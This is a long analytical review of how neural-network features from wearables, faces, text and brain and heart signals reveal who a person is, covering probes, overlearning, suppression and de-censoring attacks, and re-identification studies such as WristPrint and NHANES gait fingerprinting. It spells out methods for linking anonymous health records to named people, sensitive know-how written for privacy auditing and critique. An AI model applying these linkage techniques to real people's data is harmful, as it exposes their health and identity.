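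Poor fitting may also explain the low score on raw signals. Gravity shifts real accelerometer readings away from zero by an amount that depends on the sensor's tilt, and four people are unlikely to have worn all their sensors at the same angles. A linear classifier should be able to use these differences in the raw readings, yet it scored barely above chance. The classifier for three wearers has over 10,000 weights, and neighbouring readings are nearly identical. If the researchers did not rescale channels with different units, or stopped the fitting early, logistic regression may have scored far lower than it could have.

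The Opportunity dataset is public, so the sine-wave explanation could be tested with three logistic regressions: one on the means, one on the variances, and one on the raw windows after rescaling each channel. If the means alone scored well above the raw signal's 0.352, the original raw-signal classifier was badly fitted, and a better fit on the same data would close part of the gap. If the means scored near chance and the variances scored close to the 0.849 achieved with both, the explanation would be right.

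On USC-HAD, the mean and variance reached only 0.140, so the overall size of the movement in each channel is not enough to tell 13 people apart. The network's features reached 0.657, so they must capture something finer, perhaps the strength of particular rhythms, the shape of a footfall or the timing between channels. *Toward Privacy in IoT Mobile Devices for Activity Recognition* offers some support for the first possibility. In that work, frequency-domain features distinguished users, while time-domain features were useful for distinguishing activities. The network also gives the probe far more numbers to combine.

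### Does activity training make wearers easier to tell apart?

Iwasawa and colleagues tentatively suggested that a network trained on activities separates people because combining patterns specific to individual wearers may be easier to learn than finding patterns that hold for everyone. In the extreme case, the network would learn a separate detector for each wearer, not just for each style of walking.

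This would fit with the fact that networks still perform worse on new people, a problem that *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) aims to reduce. But networks would also do so if new users simply moved in unfamiliar ways.

There are at least two other explanations. Some traits of the wearer, such as stride length, may help a network interpret anyone's movements, so it could learn to measure them for any wearer. Or the network's random initial filters may already make wearers easy to distinguish, and training may fail to remove the differences.

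Experiments with images suggest that the last explanation is plausible. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, with the three properties varying independently. Linear probes could decode all three properties from the untrained networks. Training on one property made it easier to decode and the others harder, though probe accuracy for the others stayed above chance. Training may therefore reduce a probe's accuracy on a property unrelated to the task without bringing it down to chance.

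Kleinman and colleagues found that the effect can also change direction during training. They trained an image network to classify pictures only by whether their class number was even or odd. Usable information about the exact class rose early in training, and the network later discarded it. In a simpler task with coloured checkerboards, the last layer of a small network ended up with practically no usable information about a colour that was irrelevant to the task. Training therefore does not inevitably leave personal information in the features.

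Song and Shmatikov's face experiments count against the idea that a network needs examples of different people or groups to separate them. The researchers trained networks to classify gender using faces of only one race, then tried to infer race from the features those networks produced for faces of four races. The accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on the race used for training, compared with 62.2% when the training faces included all four races and 42.5% for always guessing the most common race.

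To test the explanation for movement data, researchers could divide a large group of people into two halves and train an encoder on the activities of one half. At regular points during training, including before it begins, they would fit identity probes separately for each half, with the same number of people and the same amount of data. The training and test windows for the probe should come from different days. Repeating the experiment with the halves swapped would prevent one half's more distinctive walkers from deciding the result. The explanations predict different outcomes:

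| Explanation | Probe accuracy on people used to train the encoder | Probe accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal patterns of the training wearers | Rises during training | Rises much less |
| General traits that help with activities | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Differences left over from random filters | Starts high, then stays level or falls | Does the same |

A network may easily learn a separate pattern for each wearer when it trains on three people, but this becomes harder with three thousand. If the tentative explanation is correct, the advantage in identifying training wearers should shrink as researchers add people while keeping the total number of windows and the size of the network constant. Opportunity has three training wearers per round, which is close to the most favourable case for learning wearer-specific patterns.

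### Weak and strong attackers

The gap between two inputs depends on the attacker's classifier, and a 2026 audit of eye tracking contains a striking example. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tried to identify 36 people from the output of a gaze-estimation network trained on other people. The network's estimate of where someone is looking consists of three numbers. The researchers also rounded each estimate to the nearest point on a grid and tested the rounding error, another three numbers. The rounding error is a function of the estimate, so it cannot contain more information about identity. The chance level was 2.8%:

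| Attacker's classifier | Gaze estimate | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.3% | 34.1% |
| Small neural network | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 84.6% | 81.3% |

Most of the 30-point gap came from the weakness of the linear classifier. The rounding error is hardly safer to release against the nearest-neighbour classifier, but an auditor who used only the linear classifier would conclude that it is much safer.

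The same audit shows that learned features do not always reveal more than the input. The small neural network identified people with 97.7% accuracy from the original eye images and 94.3% from features the gaze network had computed from simulated lensless versions of those images. A linear classifier reached 97.2% on the lensless measurements themselves. One likely reason is that a camera fixed in front of the eye records each person in a similar position and lighting from frame to frame, so there is no random phase to average out. Six numbers describing the image's position and brightness gave 95.5% accuracy. Each person's images came from a single sequence, so the scores may depend heavily on how the headset was positioned during that recording.

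A weak attacker, who can only fit a simple classifier or has few labelled recordings, may be able to identify the wearer from learned features but only guess from raw signals. Raw signals are a low barrier, however, because an attacker can compute their variances with a line of code or run them through someone else's encoder before fitting the classifier. Such a classifier may need very few labelled examples, as *TransfHAR* showed for activities.

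A strong attacker can train a network on labelled raw signals, and such networks do identify people from their movements. With enough data and a good enough network, this attacker learns no more from the features than from the raw signal, and may learn less if the encoder has discarded personal details. Learned features therefore leak more than raw data only to attackers with limited ability to process the raw data.

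Even a strong attacker needs earlier recordings of the people they want to identify. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of networks for brain-wave recordings, reports strong matches between features and people only when the attacker has reference data for the candidates.

When a watch sends only features, the recipient cannot use the raw signals instead, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of the wearer's risk. That risk depends on how well the best classifier available to the recipient can identify people from the features. A linear probe can show that the risk is high. In *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a linear probe on features from brain-wave recordings picked the right person out of 15 with 48% accuracy in a recording session it had not seen, about seven times the chance level. When the researchers shuffled the names, accuracy fell to chance, so the result was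 not an artefact of the probe. But a linear probe cannot show that the risk is low, since in the sine-wave example it would fail even on the raw window, which identifies the wearer perfectly.

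## Identity tests on networks trained for other goals

The 2017 experiment used two datasets and one network design. If networks tend to learn identity while being trained for something else, the effect should also appear with other kinds of data and training. Researchers have since found it in networks that process faces, text, brain signals and heart signals. The evidence is less direct for the large motion encoders of 2026.

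### Overlearning in face and text networks

Song and Shmatikov use the term overlearning for when a network trained for a simple goal also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that goal. They tested seven networks on photographs, text and medical records, but used no data from wearables.

One of the networks classified face images by gender. Its data came from the 74,000 FaceScrub images, showing 500 people, that the researchers could still download. The network was 98.8% accurate, and its last hidden layer turned each image into a vector of 64 numbers. To test whether they could also identify people from these vectors, the researchers acted as an attacker, training a probe on the vectors of named images and applying it to those of unseen images. They used half as many named images as the network had for training, and their probe was a network with hidden layers of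 256 and 128 units.

The attack identified the right person in 33.65% of the test images, while always guessing the most common person would have been right for 1.42%. Gender alone cannot explain the difference. If the vectors revealed only gender, an attacker could do no better than guess the most common man for every male face and the most common woman for every female face. Each of them appears in at most 1.42% of the images, so these guesses would be right at most 2.84% of the time.

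The text networks gave similar results. With features from a network that estimated Twitter users' ages, the attack picked the author of a tweet out of 151 people 38.5% of the time, against 6.9% for guessing. With features from a network that predicted Yelp review scores, it picked the reviewer out of 137 people 33.1% of the time, against 15.9% for guessing.

As in the 2017 experiment, the people being identified had probably also supplied training examples for the network, so these scores may not hold for people whose data it was not trained on. The attack network is also more flexible than the logistic regression used in 2017, so comparing the percentages directly is meaningless.

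### Attempts to suppress identity

Song and Shmatikov then tried to remove the sensitive attribute from the features, using two methods. In adversarial training, a network *D* tries to infer the attribute *s* from the features *z* while the encoder *E* and the classifier *C* learn to predict the intended label *y* and to make *D* fail:

min over *E*, *C*, max over *D*: average of [*γ* log *p*(*s*|*z*) − log *p*(*y*|*z*)]

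The number *γ* sets how much hiding the attribute counts relative to the main task. The other method uses no opponent. It maximises

*I*(*z*;*y*) − *β* *I*(*z*;*x*) − *λ* *I*(*z*;*s*)

so the encoder gains by keeping information about the label and loses by keeping information about the attribute. It also loses by keeping information about the input *x* in general. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so the researchers optimised an approximation.

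The table gives the accuracy of the attack, with accuracy on the network's main task in brackets:

| Main task and attribute under attack | Guessing the attribute | No suppression | Adversarial training | Information method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; identity of the face | 1.4% | 33.7% (98.8%) | 30.2% (97.9%) | 10.6% (97.7%) |
| Indoors or outdoors; type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% (91.4%) | 12.6% (90.8%) | 2.3% (89.8%) |
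| Age; author of the tweet | 6.9% | 38.5% (76.2%) | 34.3% (58.0%) | not tested |
| Review score; author of the review | 15.9% | 33.1% (57.8%) | 27.3% (56.8%) | not tested |

Adversarial training barely protected the faces. On tweets, it lowered the attack's accuracy by four points and the main task's by 18. Raising *γ* hurt the main task on faces and tweets but left the attack about as accurate, and on reviews it made the attack more accurate. Earlier researchers reported better protection, but they tested it with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary they used in training. Song and Shmatikov used the same design for the training adversary and the attack.

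They also built a stronger attack, called de-censoring. The attacker first trains their own network to recognise the attribute, without suppression. The attacker then trains a small converter to predict, from a suppressed vector, the vector that the attacker's own network gives for the same image, and finally trains the classifier on the converted vectors. For faces under adversarial training, this raised accuracy from 30.2% to 40.4%, which is higher than the simple attack achieved on the network with no suppression. The paper lists the gain as 12.2 points, which does not match its own starting figure, so the exact size is uncertain. The converter cannot add information, so the simple attack must have missed some that was still in the suppressed vectors.

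Song and Shmatikov's figures for scenes do not support their conclusion that neither method can prevent overlearning without destroying the network's accuracy on its main task. The information method cut the attack's success rate to 2.3% while lowering main-task accuracy by 1.6 points, and de-censoring raised the success rate to only 3.1%. By the same reasoning as for gender, an attacker who knew only whether a scene was indoors or outdoors could reach up to 2.7%. For faces, the information method lowered gender accuracy by about one point and cut the attack's success rate by two thirds, but de-censoring brought it back up to 16.4%, more than ten times the rate for guessing.

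An attacker who holds the whole network can also ignore the suppressed layer and use an earlier one. The researchers took layers from the ordinary gender network and fine-tuned them to identify people, using a labelled set 4% as large as the original data. The fine-tuned network was 15 points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same small set. Suppressing identity in the later layers left much of this advantage in place. Suppressing it in the first layer with *γ* = 0.5 removed nearly all of the advantage and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points. With *γ* = 1, gender accuracy fell by 45 points, to no better than guessing. Whoever chooses *γ* therefore has to test several layers.

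Both methods need a list of the attributes to hide and training examples labelled with them. A company could label its training data by wearer, but it has no such labels for its future customers. The brain-signal experiment described below partly answers whether suppression learned on one group protects another.

### Why a network learns more than its task

To see where overlearning arises, Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained on gender with one trained on identity. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The networks' early layers learned very similar features early in training, and on FaceScrub even the later layers were similar. Classifying gender and identifying individuals seem to rely on much the same measurements of a face.

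They conjecture that variety in the training data explains this. They trained one gender network on 50 people and another on 500, with the same total number of images, and the one trained on 50 people stayed closer to its random starting point. They suggest that varied data push a network towards more general features, which are useful for tasks that nobody intended, including identification. For wearables, this would mean that adding people to the training data could make strangers easier to tell apart.

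The comparison does not show that much, because Song and Shmatikov did not report how well people could be identified from each network's features. Moving a network's weights further from their random values makes its features more revealing only if features computed with random weights reveal less to begin with.

### The untrained encoder as a control

Filters with random weights may already make people easier to tell apart, so only a probe on an untrained copy of the same network can show how much training adds. The 2017 comparison lacks this control. On USC-HAD, the raw signal scored 0.100 and the trained network's features scored 0.657. Learning to recognise activities could account for nearly all of that gap, or for very little of it if an untrained copy would have scored, for example, 0.60.

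Cheng, Goh and colleagues at Apple did include an untrained encoder in *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals* (2020). They used recordings from 64 scalp electrodes, made while volunteers moved or imagined moving their fists and feet. They trained an encoder on 90 people without movement labels, and it turned each two-second window into 256 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to identify 16 other people, using 75% of their data, and tested it on the remaining 25%, with no overlap. They ran a similar test on heart signals from 22 people whose data had not been used to train the encoder.

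Cheng and colleagues used contrastive training. They distorted each window in two ways, for example by blanking out a stretch or shifting it in time, and trained the encoder to give the two versions similar vectors while keeping them away from the vectors of other windows. Most of those other windows come from other people, so the encoder can easily lower the loss by encoding traits that stay constant in one person and differ between people. The researchers expected such traits, along with differences in sensor placement, to dominate the features. To counter this, they tried comparing each window only with others from the same person, and they also tried adding adversarial training.

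| Encoder | Brain signals, 16 people | Heart signals, 22 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level, with equal data per person | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Random weights | 55.9% | 41.4% |
| Contrastive training without distortions | 48.8% | 67.5% |
| Contrastive training | 88.6% | 84.7% |
| Comparing windows within one person only | 68.4% | 81.6% |
| Contrastive and adversarial training | 73.0% | 76.1% |

The untrained encoder identified people from their brain signals nine times as often as chance. Its accuracy was about 60% of the way from chance to that of the fully trained encoder for brain signals, and 46% for heart signals. Full training added 33 points for brain signals and 43 for heart signals, but training on brain signals without distortions gave a lower score than the untrained encoder.

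Cheng and colleagues did not report a probe on the raw signal, so their figures cannot be used to work out how much the untrained encoder gained over the raw readings. The 2017 study tested the raw signal but not an untrained encoder. The training also differed, since the Apple encoder was trained without activity labels. The percentages should not be applied to wrist movement, but there too, much of a trained network's high score may come from the network's structure.

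The test also does not measure whether people can be recognised at a later date. The training and test portions did not overlap, but both could include data from the same recording session, so a probe could have benefited from how the electrodes sat on each person's head.

Suppression gave new people only partial protection. Adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy on 16 people outside the training set by almost 16 points, even though the opponent was trained to identify only the 90 training volunteers. Accuracy was still 17 points higher than with the untrained encoder and more than eleven times chance. Comparing windows within one person, which involves no opponent, lowered it further.

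When the researchers used some of the 16 people's own data to fit a classifier for four imagined movements, adversarial training to hide identity raised its accuracy to 50.3%, from 46.6% with ordinary contrastive training. Identity was harder to hide in heart signals without losing task accuracy. Some heartbeat types occurred mainly in certain people, and beat classification was best with very weak suppression, which left identification accuracy at 82.9%, compared with 84.7% without suppression.

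### Contrastive training on motion data

Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2025), in *Subject Invariant Contrastive Learning for Human Activity Recognition*, applied a related idea to motion sensors. Their aim was better recognition for new people, not privacy. Ordinary contrastive training minimises, for each window *i*,

−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/*τ*) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₐ/*τ*) ]

Here *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the vectors of two distorted versions of the window, and the sum runs over the other windows in the batch. The product *z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and *τ* controls how sharply the loss changes with similarity. The loss falls when these two vectors move closer together or when the vectors of other windows move away.

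Yarici and colleagues split the sum into windows from the same person and windows from other people, and multiply the same-person part by a weight *Q*. Suppose the top of the fraction is 5, the same-person part of the sum is 6 and the other part is 4. The ordinary loss is −ln(5/10), or 0.69. With *Q* = 2, it is −ln(5/16), or 1.16. These are the rewards for halving each part of the sum:

| Change | Ordinary loss falls by | Reweighted loss falls by |
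|---|---|---|
| Same-person part from 6 to 3 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Other-people part from 4 to 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

So the encoder gains more by telling one person's windows apart than by telling people apart. For separating windows from the same person, activity is far more useful than arm length, which cannot distinguish two windows from the same arm.

The researchers checked the effect on motion data from DARai, a dataset of everyday activities at home and in an office. After ordinary contrastive training, two windows from one person were typically more similar than two windows picked from the whole dataset. After reweighting, the two distributions of similarity lay much closer together. Activity recognition improved slightly on all three datasets. These are the accuracies of a linear classifier on the frozen features of the motion sensors:

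| Dataset | People | Ordinary contrastive training | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTD-MHAD | 10 | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| MMAct | 20 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| DARai | 20 | 15.0% | 16.2% |

The gains are between one and two points and are reported without margins of error, but they suggest that the encoder lost nothing useful when its vectors stopped clustering by person.

Yarici and colleagues measured similarity rather than training a classifier to identify people, so their evidence of how identifiable people are is indirect. Similarity can overstate the risk, because windows from one person may resemble each other for reasons such as the activity or the room. It can also understate the risk. Suppose every vector from wearer A is (1, 0.01) and every vector from wearer B is (1, −0.01). The cosine similarity between the two wearers is 0.9998, almost the same as the value of 1 within each wearer, yet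 a linear classifier can separate them perfectly using the sign of the second number. The high similarity before reweighting is good reason to suspect that a classifier would have identified people, but the lower similarity afterwards does not show that one would have failed.

### The large motion models of 2026

Encoders for motion data have grown a great deal since 2017. *Inertia-1* (Xu and colleagues) compares ten ways of training an encoder and covers more than 1,000 trained models. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) presents Sensori, which turns a whole day of wrist movement into 768 numbers. *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data* (Tarale, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bio-PM, which cuts the signal wherever the acceleration changes sign and learns to fill in missing pieces of movement.

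| Model | Training recordings | People | Tests of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia-1 | up to 18.2 million hours | over 115,000 | Activities, freezing while walking, diseases |
| Sensori | about 12 million hours | 91,037 | Activities, sex, age, body mass, habits, diseases |
| Bio-PM | about 28,000 hours | about 11,000 | Activities |

None of the three papers reports in its main text how often the features identify the wearer. Tarale and colleagues do warn that movement patterns can contain "identifying behavioral signatures" and say that anyone deploying such a model should consider the risk of re-identification.

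The features contain personal information. Wang and colleagues used Sensori's features to predict the sex of people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with an AUROC of 0.996. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the correct order, so guessing scores 0.5. With two hand-made features, the mean and standard deviation of acceleration, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.64 across four study populations. Sensori's features also predicted age and body mass index, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.73 between predicted and true values. None of these people had contributed to the encoder's training. In *Inertia-1*, the best encoders reached an AUROC of 0.81 for depression, which the researchers inferred from antidepressant use, and 0.79 for diabetes, which they inferred from insulin use.

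Other open models show the same tendency. *Foundation models for movement data* (Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff, 2026) compared four of them on 19 tasks and found that their frozen features were strongest at inferring demographic traits (age, weight and height). The data include USC-HAD, which gave the most striking result of 2017, but none of the tasks is to identify the wearer.

Predicting such traits falls far short of identifying a person. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.84 for age gives about 0.9 bits of information, and one of 0.73 for body mass gives about 0.6 bits. Sex adds at most one bit. Together, the three traits give roughly 2.4 bits, enough to cut a list of candidates to about a fifth. Picking one person out of the 94,089 UK Biobank participants in the Sensori data takes 16.5 bits. The features contain much more information than these three traits,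 but only an identity test can show whether it is enough to identify someone.

Sensori comes closest to such a test, because identity was part of its training. For the last 50 of 300 passes through the data, Wang and colleagues added a contrastive loss that pulls together two days from the same person and pushes apart days from different people, the opposite of what Yarici and colleagues did. They wanted to capture stable traits in a person's movement, which help predict health. In UK Biobank participants who were not in the training data, the median cosine similarity was 0.941 between two days from the same person (interquartile range 0.929 to 0.952) and 0.614 between days from different people (0.583 to 0.641).

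The gap is wide enough to suggest that linkage is feasible. Its reliability would depend on how many strangers move almost exactly like the person being matched, which medians don't show. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 resembles a given person as closely as that person's own next day does. Among 90,000 people, about nine strangers would then match as well as the right person, but a study with 100 participants would almost never include one. Each person's data also came from a single period of about a week, with the same device on the same wrist, so part of the similarity may come from the device or how the person wore it.

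Wang and colleagues have published Sensori's weights, so anyone with suitable recordings could run the missing test. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) describes the procedure for brain scans, in which the attacker runs the same frozen encoder on a second set of scans and looks for matches. For Sensori, the equivalent test would match days recorded months apart and count how often the nearest vector belongs to the right person, for lists of different lengths.

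Audits of pretrained encoders for other body signals have also tested for leaks beyond identity. Some check whether a person's recordings were in the training data, as *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) does for heart signals. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* examines three encoders for brain signals. Adding noise to the released vectors made people harder to match, but an attacker could still recover the strength of their brain waves at different frequencies. A decoder trained to do this on one encoder's vectors also worked on vectors from the other two after a linear conversion, when tested on people who were not in its training data.

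## Identifying people from movement recorded in daily life

The large motion encoders have not been tested on identifying people, so it is unclear how easily anyone could pick out one wearer among thousands. Researchers have partly answered this question by training other models on recordings labelled with people's identities to learn whatever sets people apart. The results show how much the signal reveals about the wearer, but an encoder trained on activities may discard much of that information. Even if a purpose-built model matches 94% of people, someone using the features a fitness watch sends might match fewer.

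### Matching an employee to an anonymous record

An insurer that rewards customers for wearing activity trackers might try to link their recordings to those in a published health study that omits names but includes who smoked or was in pain. In *WristPrint*, Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021) tested such an attack on 353 employees in many professions, who wore a wrist sensor daily for ten weeks while living as usual. The sensors produced 190,078 hours of usable accelerometer data, about 540 hours per person, at 25 readings a second.

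Saleheen and colleagues ran an open-set test, in which they enrolled 226 people in the database and used the other 127 as strangers whom the model should reject.

The network processes 20 seconds of movement at a time. Two convolutional layers, each with 120 filters, detect small wrist movements, and a recurrent layer then models the order in which these movements occur. Two fully connected layers and a softmax turn the result into a probability for each enrolled person. A network with only the convolutional layers did worse, as did a classifier that used hand-designed features.

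Ordinary training on identity labels is poorly suited to strangers. It divides the feature space among the enrolled people, and a stranger's window has to land somewhere in that space, often well inside someone's territory. Saleheen and colleagues therefore added a second loss that pulls each person's windows into a tight cluster and leaves empty space between clusters. It uses two quantities:

- *C* measures how spread out each person's own windows are. For each window, the researchers average the squared distance to the same person's other windows. They take the 95th percentile of these averages for each person, so that a few odd windows do not dominate, and then average over people.
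- *D* measures how far away other people are. For each window, it is the average squared distance to the windows of the nearest other person, averaged over all windows.

The added loss is (1 + *α*)*C* − *D*, where *α* sets how large the gaps should be relative to the clusters. With *α* = 1, a spread *C* of 1 and a distance *D* of 3 give a loss of −1. If the spread doubles to 2 and the distance stays the same, the loss rises to 1.

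### Combining many windows

Twenty seconds of movement is often ambiguous, so the attack averages the network's probabilities over all the windows in a recording. In this made-up example, three people are enrolled:

| Window | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Ben scores highest in the first window, but Ana has the highest average, 0.50. The attack identifies the wearer as Ana if that average is above a chosen threshold and otherwise outputs "not present".

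Averaging helps most when the errors differ from one window to the next. If Ana is wearing heavy boots that make her walk like Ben, every window from that walk will be wrong in the same way, and adding more of them will not help. This may be why Saleheen and colleagues' results improved quickly at first and then levelled off. With walking data, they obtained these results:

| Length of the recording to be matched | Enrolled people matched to the right record | Strangers wrongly matched to someone |
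|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90.25% | 2.16% |
| 30 minutes | 94.06% | 3.49% |
| 60 minutes | 94% | 1.75% |

The middle column gives the true matching rate and the last column the false acceptance rate. Raising the threshold lowers both, so neither is very informative without the other. The researchers also tested the attack on 25 people from a separate study, none of whom were enrolled. With an hour of data, it produced a false match 1.02% of the time.

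At a false acceptance rate of 1.75%, the number of false matches depends on how many people outside the study the attacker tries. Suppose the insurer checks 10,000 customers, of whom 100 took part in the study. The attack finds 94 of those 100 but also wrongly matches about 173 of the other 9,900, so only about a third of the reported matches are correct. An employer who already knows that a particular employee took part doesn't have this problem.

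### Where the 96% for one day comes from

Saleheen and colleagues' best-known result is an average re-identification risk of 96% from releasing one day of wrist data. In *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026) describe it as identifying people with 96% accuracy from one day of data, and use it to argue for changing the US National Institutes of Health's data-sharing policy. Kumar co-wrote both papers. The figure needs two qualifications.

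The first concerns the word "risk", which here means the share of correct answers, including correct rejections:

risk = *ρ* × (true matching rate) + (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

Here *ρ* is the share of people who are in the database, which was 226/353, or 0.64. For an hour of walking, this gives 0.64 × 0.94 + 0.36 × 0.9825, or about 95.5%. But a program that always output "not present" would score 36% without identifying anyone, and it would score 99% if only one person in a hundred were in the database.

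The second is that the 96% comes from a conversion, because the researchers did not run the attack on whole days. They worked out how employees spent an average of ten hours wearing the sensor, then looked up how much walking would carry the same risk as each part of the day:

| Part of the day | Duration | Walking with about the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 480 minutes | 30 minutes |
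| Walking | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Exercise | 6 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Other movement | 90 minutes | 50 minutes |

The last column adds up to 150 minutes, and 150 minutes of walking carried a risk of 96%. Adding the parts assumes that eight hours at a desk give the attacker new information, as another half-hour of walking would, but some of that information may be redundant. The total also depends heavily on six minutes of exercise, which many people don't do every day. Without the exercise, the total falls to 110 minutes, but the risk might not fall much, since the researchers found that an hour and a half of walking was enough for a high risk.

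The differences between activities are better supported, because the researchers measured them directly with equal amounts of data. People were easiest to identify while exercising, followed by walking, and hardest to identify while stationary. Sports with bursts of movement, such as catching or dribbling a ball, were of little use for identification when the network had an hour of training data per person, but considerably more with two. When the researchers ignored activity labels and kept only windows where movement was vigorous enough to pass a cut-off, identification also improved as they raised the cut-off. The activity labels came from another network, trained on 51 people in a different study, and some are probably wrong.

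### Can movement distinguish 72 quadrillion people?

Saleheen and colleagues also estimated how many people their features could distinguish. For walking, they obtained 56 bits, which they convert to 2⁵⁶ (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) users, roughly nine million times the world's population.

The calculation compares the volume that everyone's windows occupy in the feature space with the volume that one person's windows occupy. In one dimension, if everyone's windows together follow a bell curve 16 times as wide as a single person's, the difference in entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and about 16 people fit side by side. With 14 such independent dimensions, the total is 56 bits. Small errors in the estimated spread also compound across dimensions. If each person's windows were twice as spread out in every dimension, for example because people walk differently in another season, each dimension would contribute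 3 bits. The total would fall to 42 bits, and the number of people who fit would shrink by a factor of about 16,000.

The estimate also assumes that people are spread evenly through the space. In fact they cluster around ordinary heights, weights and walking speeds, so the middle fills up long before the edges. When the researchers added people to the calculation, the estimate levelled off at around 100, which they take as a sign that the features will work for new people. But if the occupied space stops growing, each new person is also closer to the people already in it.

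The experiment's false acceptance rate contradicts the estimate that 7.2 × 10¹⁶ people could fit without overlapping. If the estimate were right, a stranger would almost never match any of the 226 enrolled people, but 1.75% of strangers did, even with an hour of walking. If those errors were spread evenly over the 226 records, a stranger had about a one in 13,000 chance of matching a particular record, which corresponds to 13.7 bits. In a city of a million people, about 77 strangers would match any given record. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more real matches.

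The units are also inconsistent, because the paper's formula uses natural logarithms but the result is given in bits. If the 56 came straight from the formula, the implied number of people would be *e*⁵⁶, or 2 × 10²⁴, rather than 2⁵⁶. The experiment included only 353 people, so it cannot show which number is right.

### Walking fingerprints in a national survey

*Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) describes a much larger attempt to identify people by how they walk. It used data from about 15,000 participants in NHANES, a US health survey that publishes its data. Participants wore a sensor on the non-dominant wrist for a week, which took 80 readings a second.

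Nobody had recorded when the participants were walking, so the researchers first ran a program that searches for the repeating pattern of steps. They excluded the 17% of participants with less than three minutes of detected walking. They combined the three axes into a single number, the overall strength of the acceleration, which does not change if the watch slips round the wrist.

The fingerprint records how the acceleration at one moment relates to the acceleration a fraction of a second earlier. Suppose the sensor reads 0.9 *g* and, 0.15 seconds later, 1.3 *g*. The researchers plot this pair as a point on a grid with cells 0.25 *g* wide, where it falls into the cell for 0.75–1.0 *g* at the earlier moment and 1.25–1.5 *g* at the later one. They count how many pairs from one second of walking fall into each of the grid's 144 cells. Repeating this for delays of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds brings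 the total to 432 numbers. Someone with a quick, jolting step fills different cells from someone who strolls.

They then fitted a separate logistic regression for each participant to distinguish that person's walking from everyone else's. They used 135 seconds of walking for training and 45 seconds for testing. The best version ranked the right person in the top 1% of the 13,367 candidates (about 134 people) 96% of the time. The top-ranked candidate was correct for 34% of participants, compared with 0.007% for random guessing.

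A list of 134 people does not identify anyone by itself, but it may be enough for an attacker who knows something else about the person. Knowing the person's sex would roughly halve the list, and also knowing their ten-year age group might leave about eight people.

The 96% figure also comes from an easy version of the test, in which the researchers drew training and test seconds at random from the same week. The median walk lasted 14 seconds. For someone with the median 17 minutes of detected walking, there is about an 84% chance that the training data include another second from the same 14-second walk as a given test second. The model may therefore recognise the walk as well as the person.

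Koffman and colleagues ran a harder test too, training on one day and testing on a later day of the same week. This was possible for 10,770 people:

| | Same days mixed | Later day |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 13,367 | 10,770 |
| Right person in the top 1% | 96% | 32% |
| Right person ranked first | 34% | 5.2% |

The later-day figures are the best from several versions of the model, and no single version achieved both. A first-choice accuracy of 5.2% is about 560 times better than guessing, so some identifying features of people's walking persist from one day to the next. But the attack's first choice would still be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

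In groups of 100 people, extending the walking data from three minutes to 30 raised later-day accuracy from 28% to 59%, still below the accuracy with mixed days. The people with that much detected walking were more active, so part of the improvement may come from the change in who was included. A faster but less precise program detected 30 minutes of walking for 15,374 people. Among all of them, accuracy was 65% with mixed days and 3.5% on a later day.

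Such an attack takes little computing power. Accuracy hardly changed when each person's model was trained on data from 500 people instead of all 13,367. Koffman and colleagues estimate that a standard computer could run the whole analysis in 21 hours, once another program has identified the periods of walking. The attack also works without the direction of movement, since Koffman and colleagues used only the overall strength of acceleration. According to Xu and colleagues, large studies often release only this measure, partly to reduce the privacy risk.

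### Identification from coarse activity totals

An attacker may not need to know how someone walks. Na, Yang and colleagues used earlier NHANES recordings from a hip sensor in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (2018). They reduced the recordings to one total for every 20 minutes, which removed the shape of individual steps but kept when and how much each person was active. They trained classifiers on Monday to Wednesday and tested them on Thursday and Friday.

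The paper reports re-identifying about 95% of adults, but most of that success came from six facts about each person: age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. These are the results for the 2003–2004 survey:

| Information available to the attacker | 4,720 adults | 2,427 children |
|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| The six facts only | 81.2% | 61.6% |
| The six facts and activity | 94.9% | 87.4% |

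The six facts alone were enough to identify four out of five adults. For the rest, the facts narrowed the possibilities to a few people, and the activity data were often enough to tell them apart. With only age, sex and activity data, the classifier identified 32% of adults.

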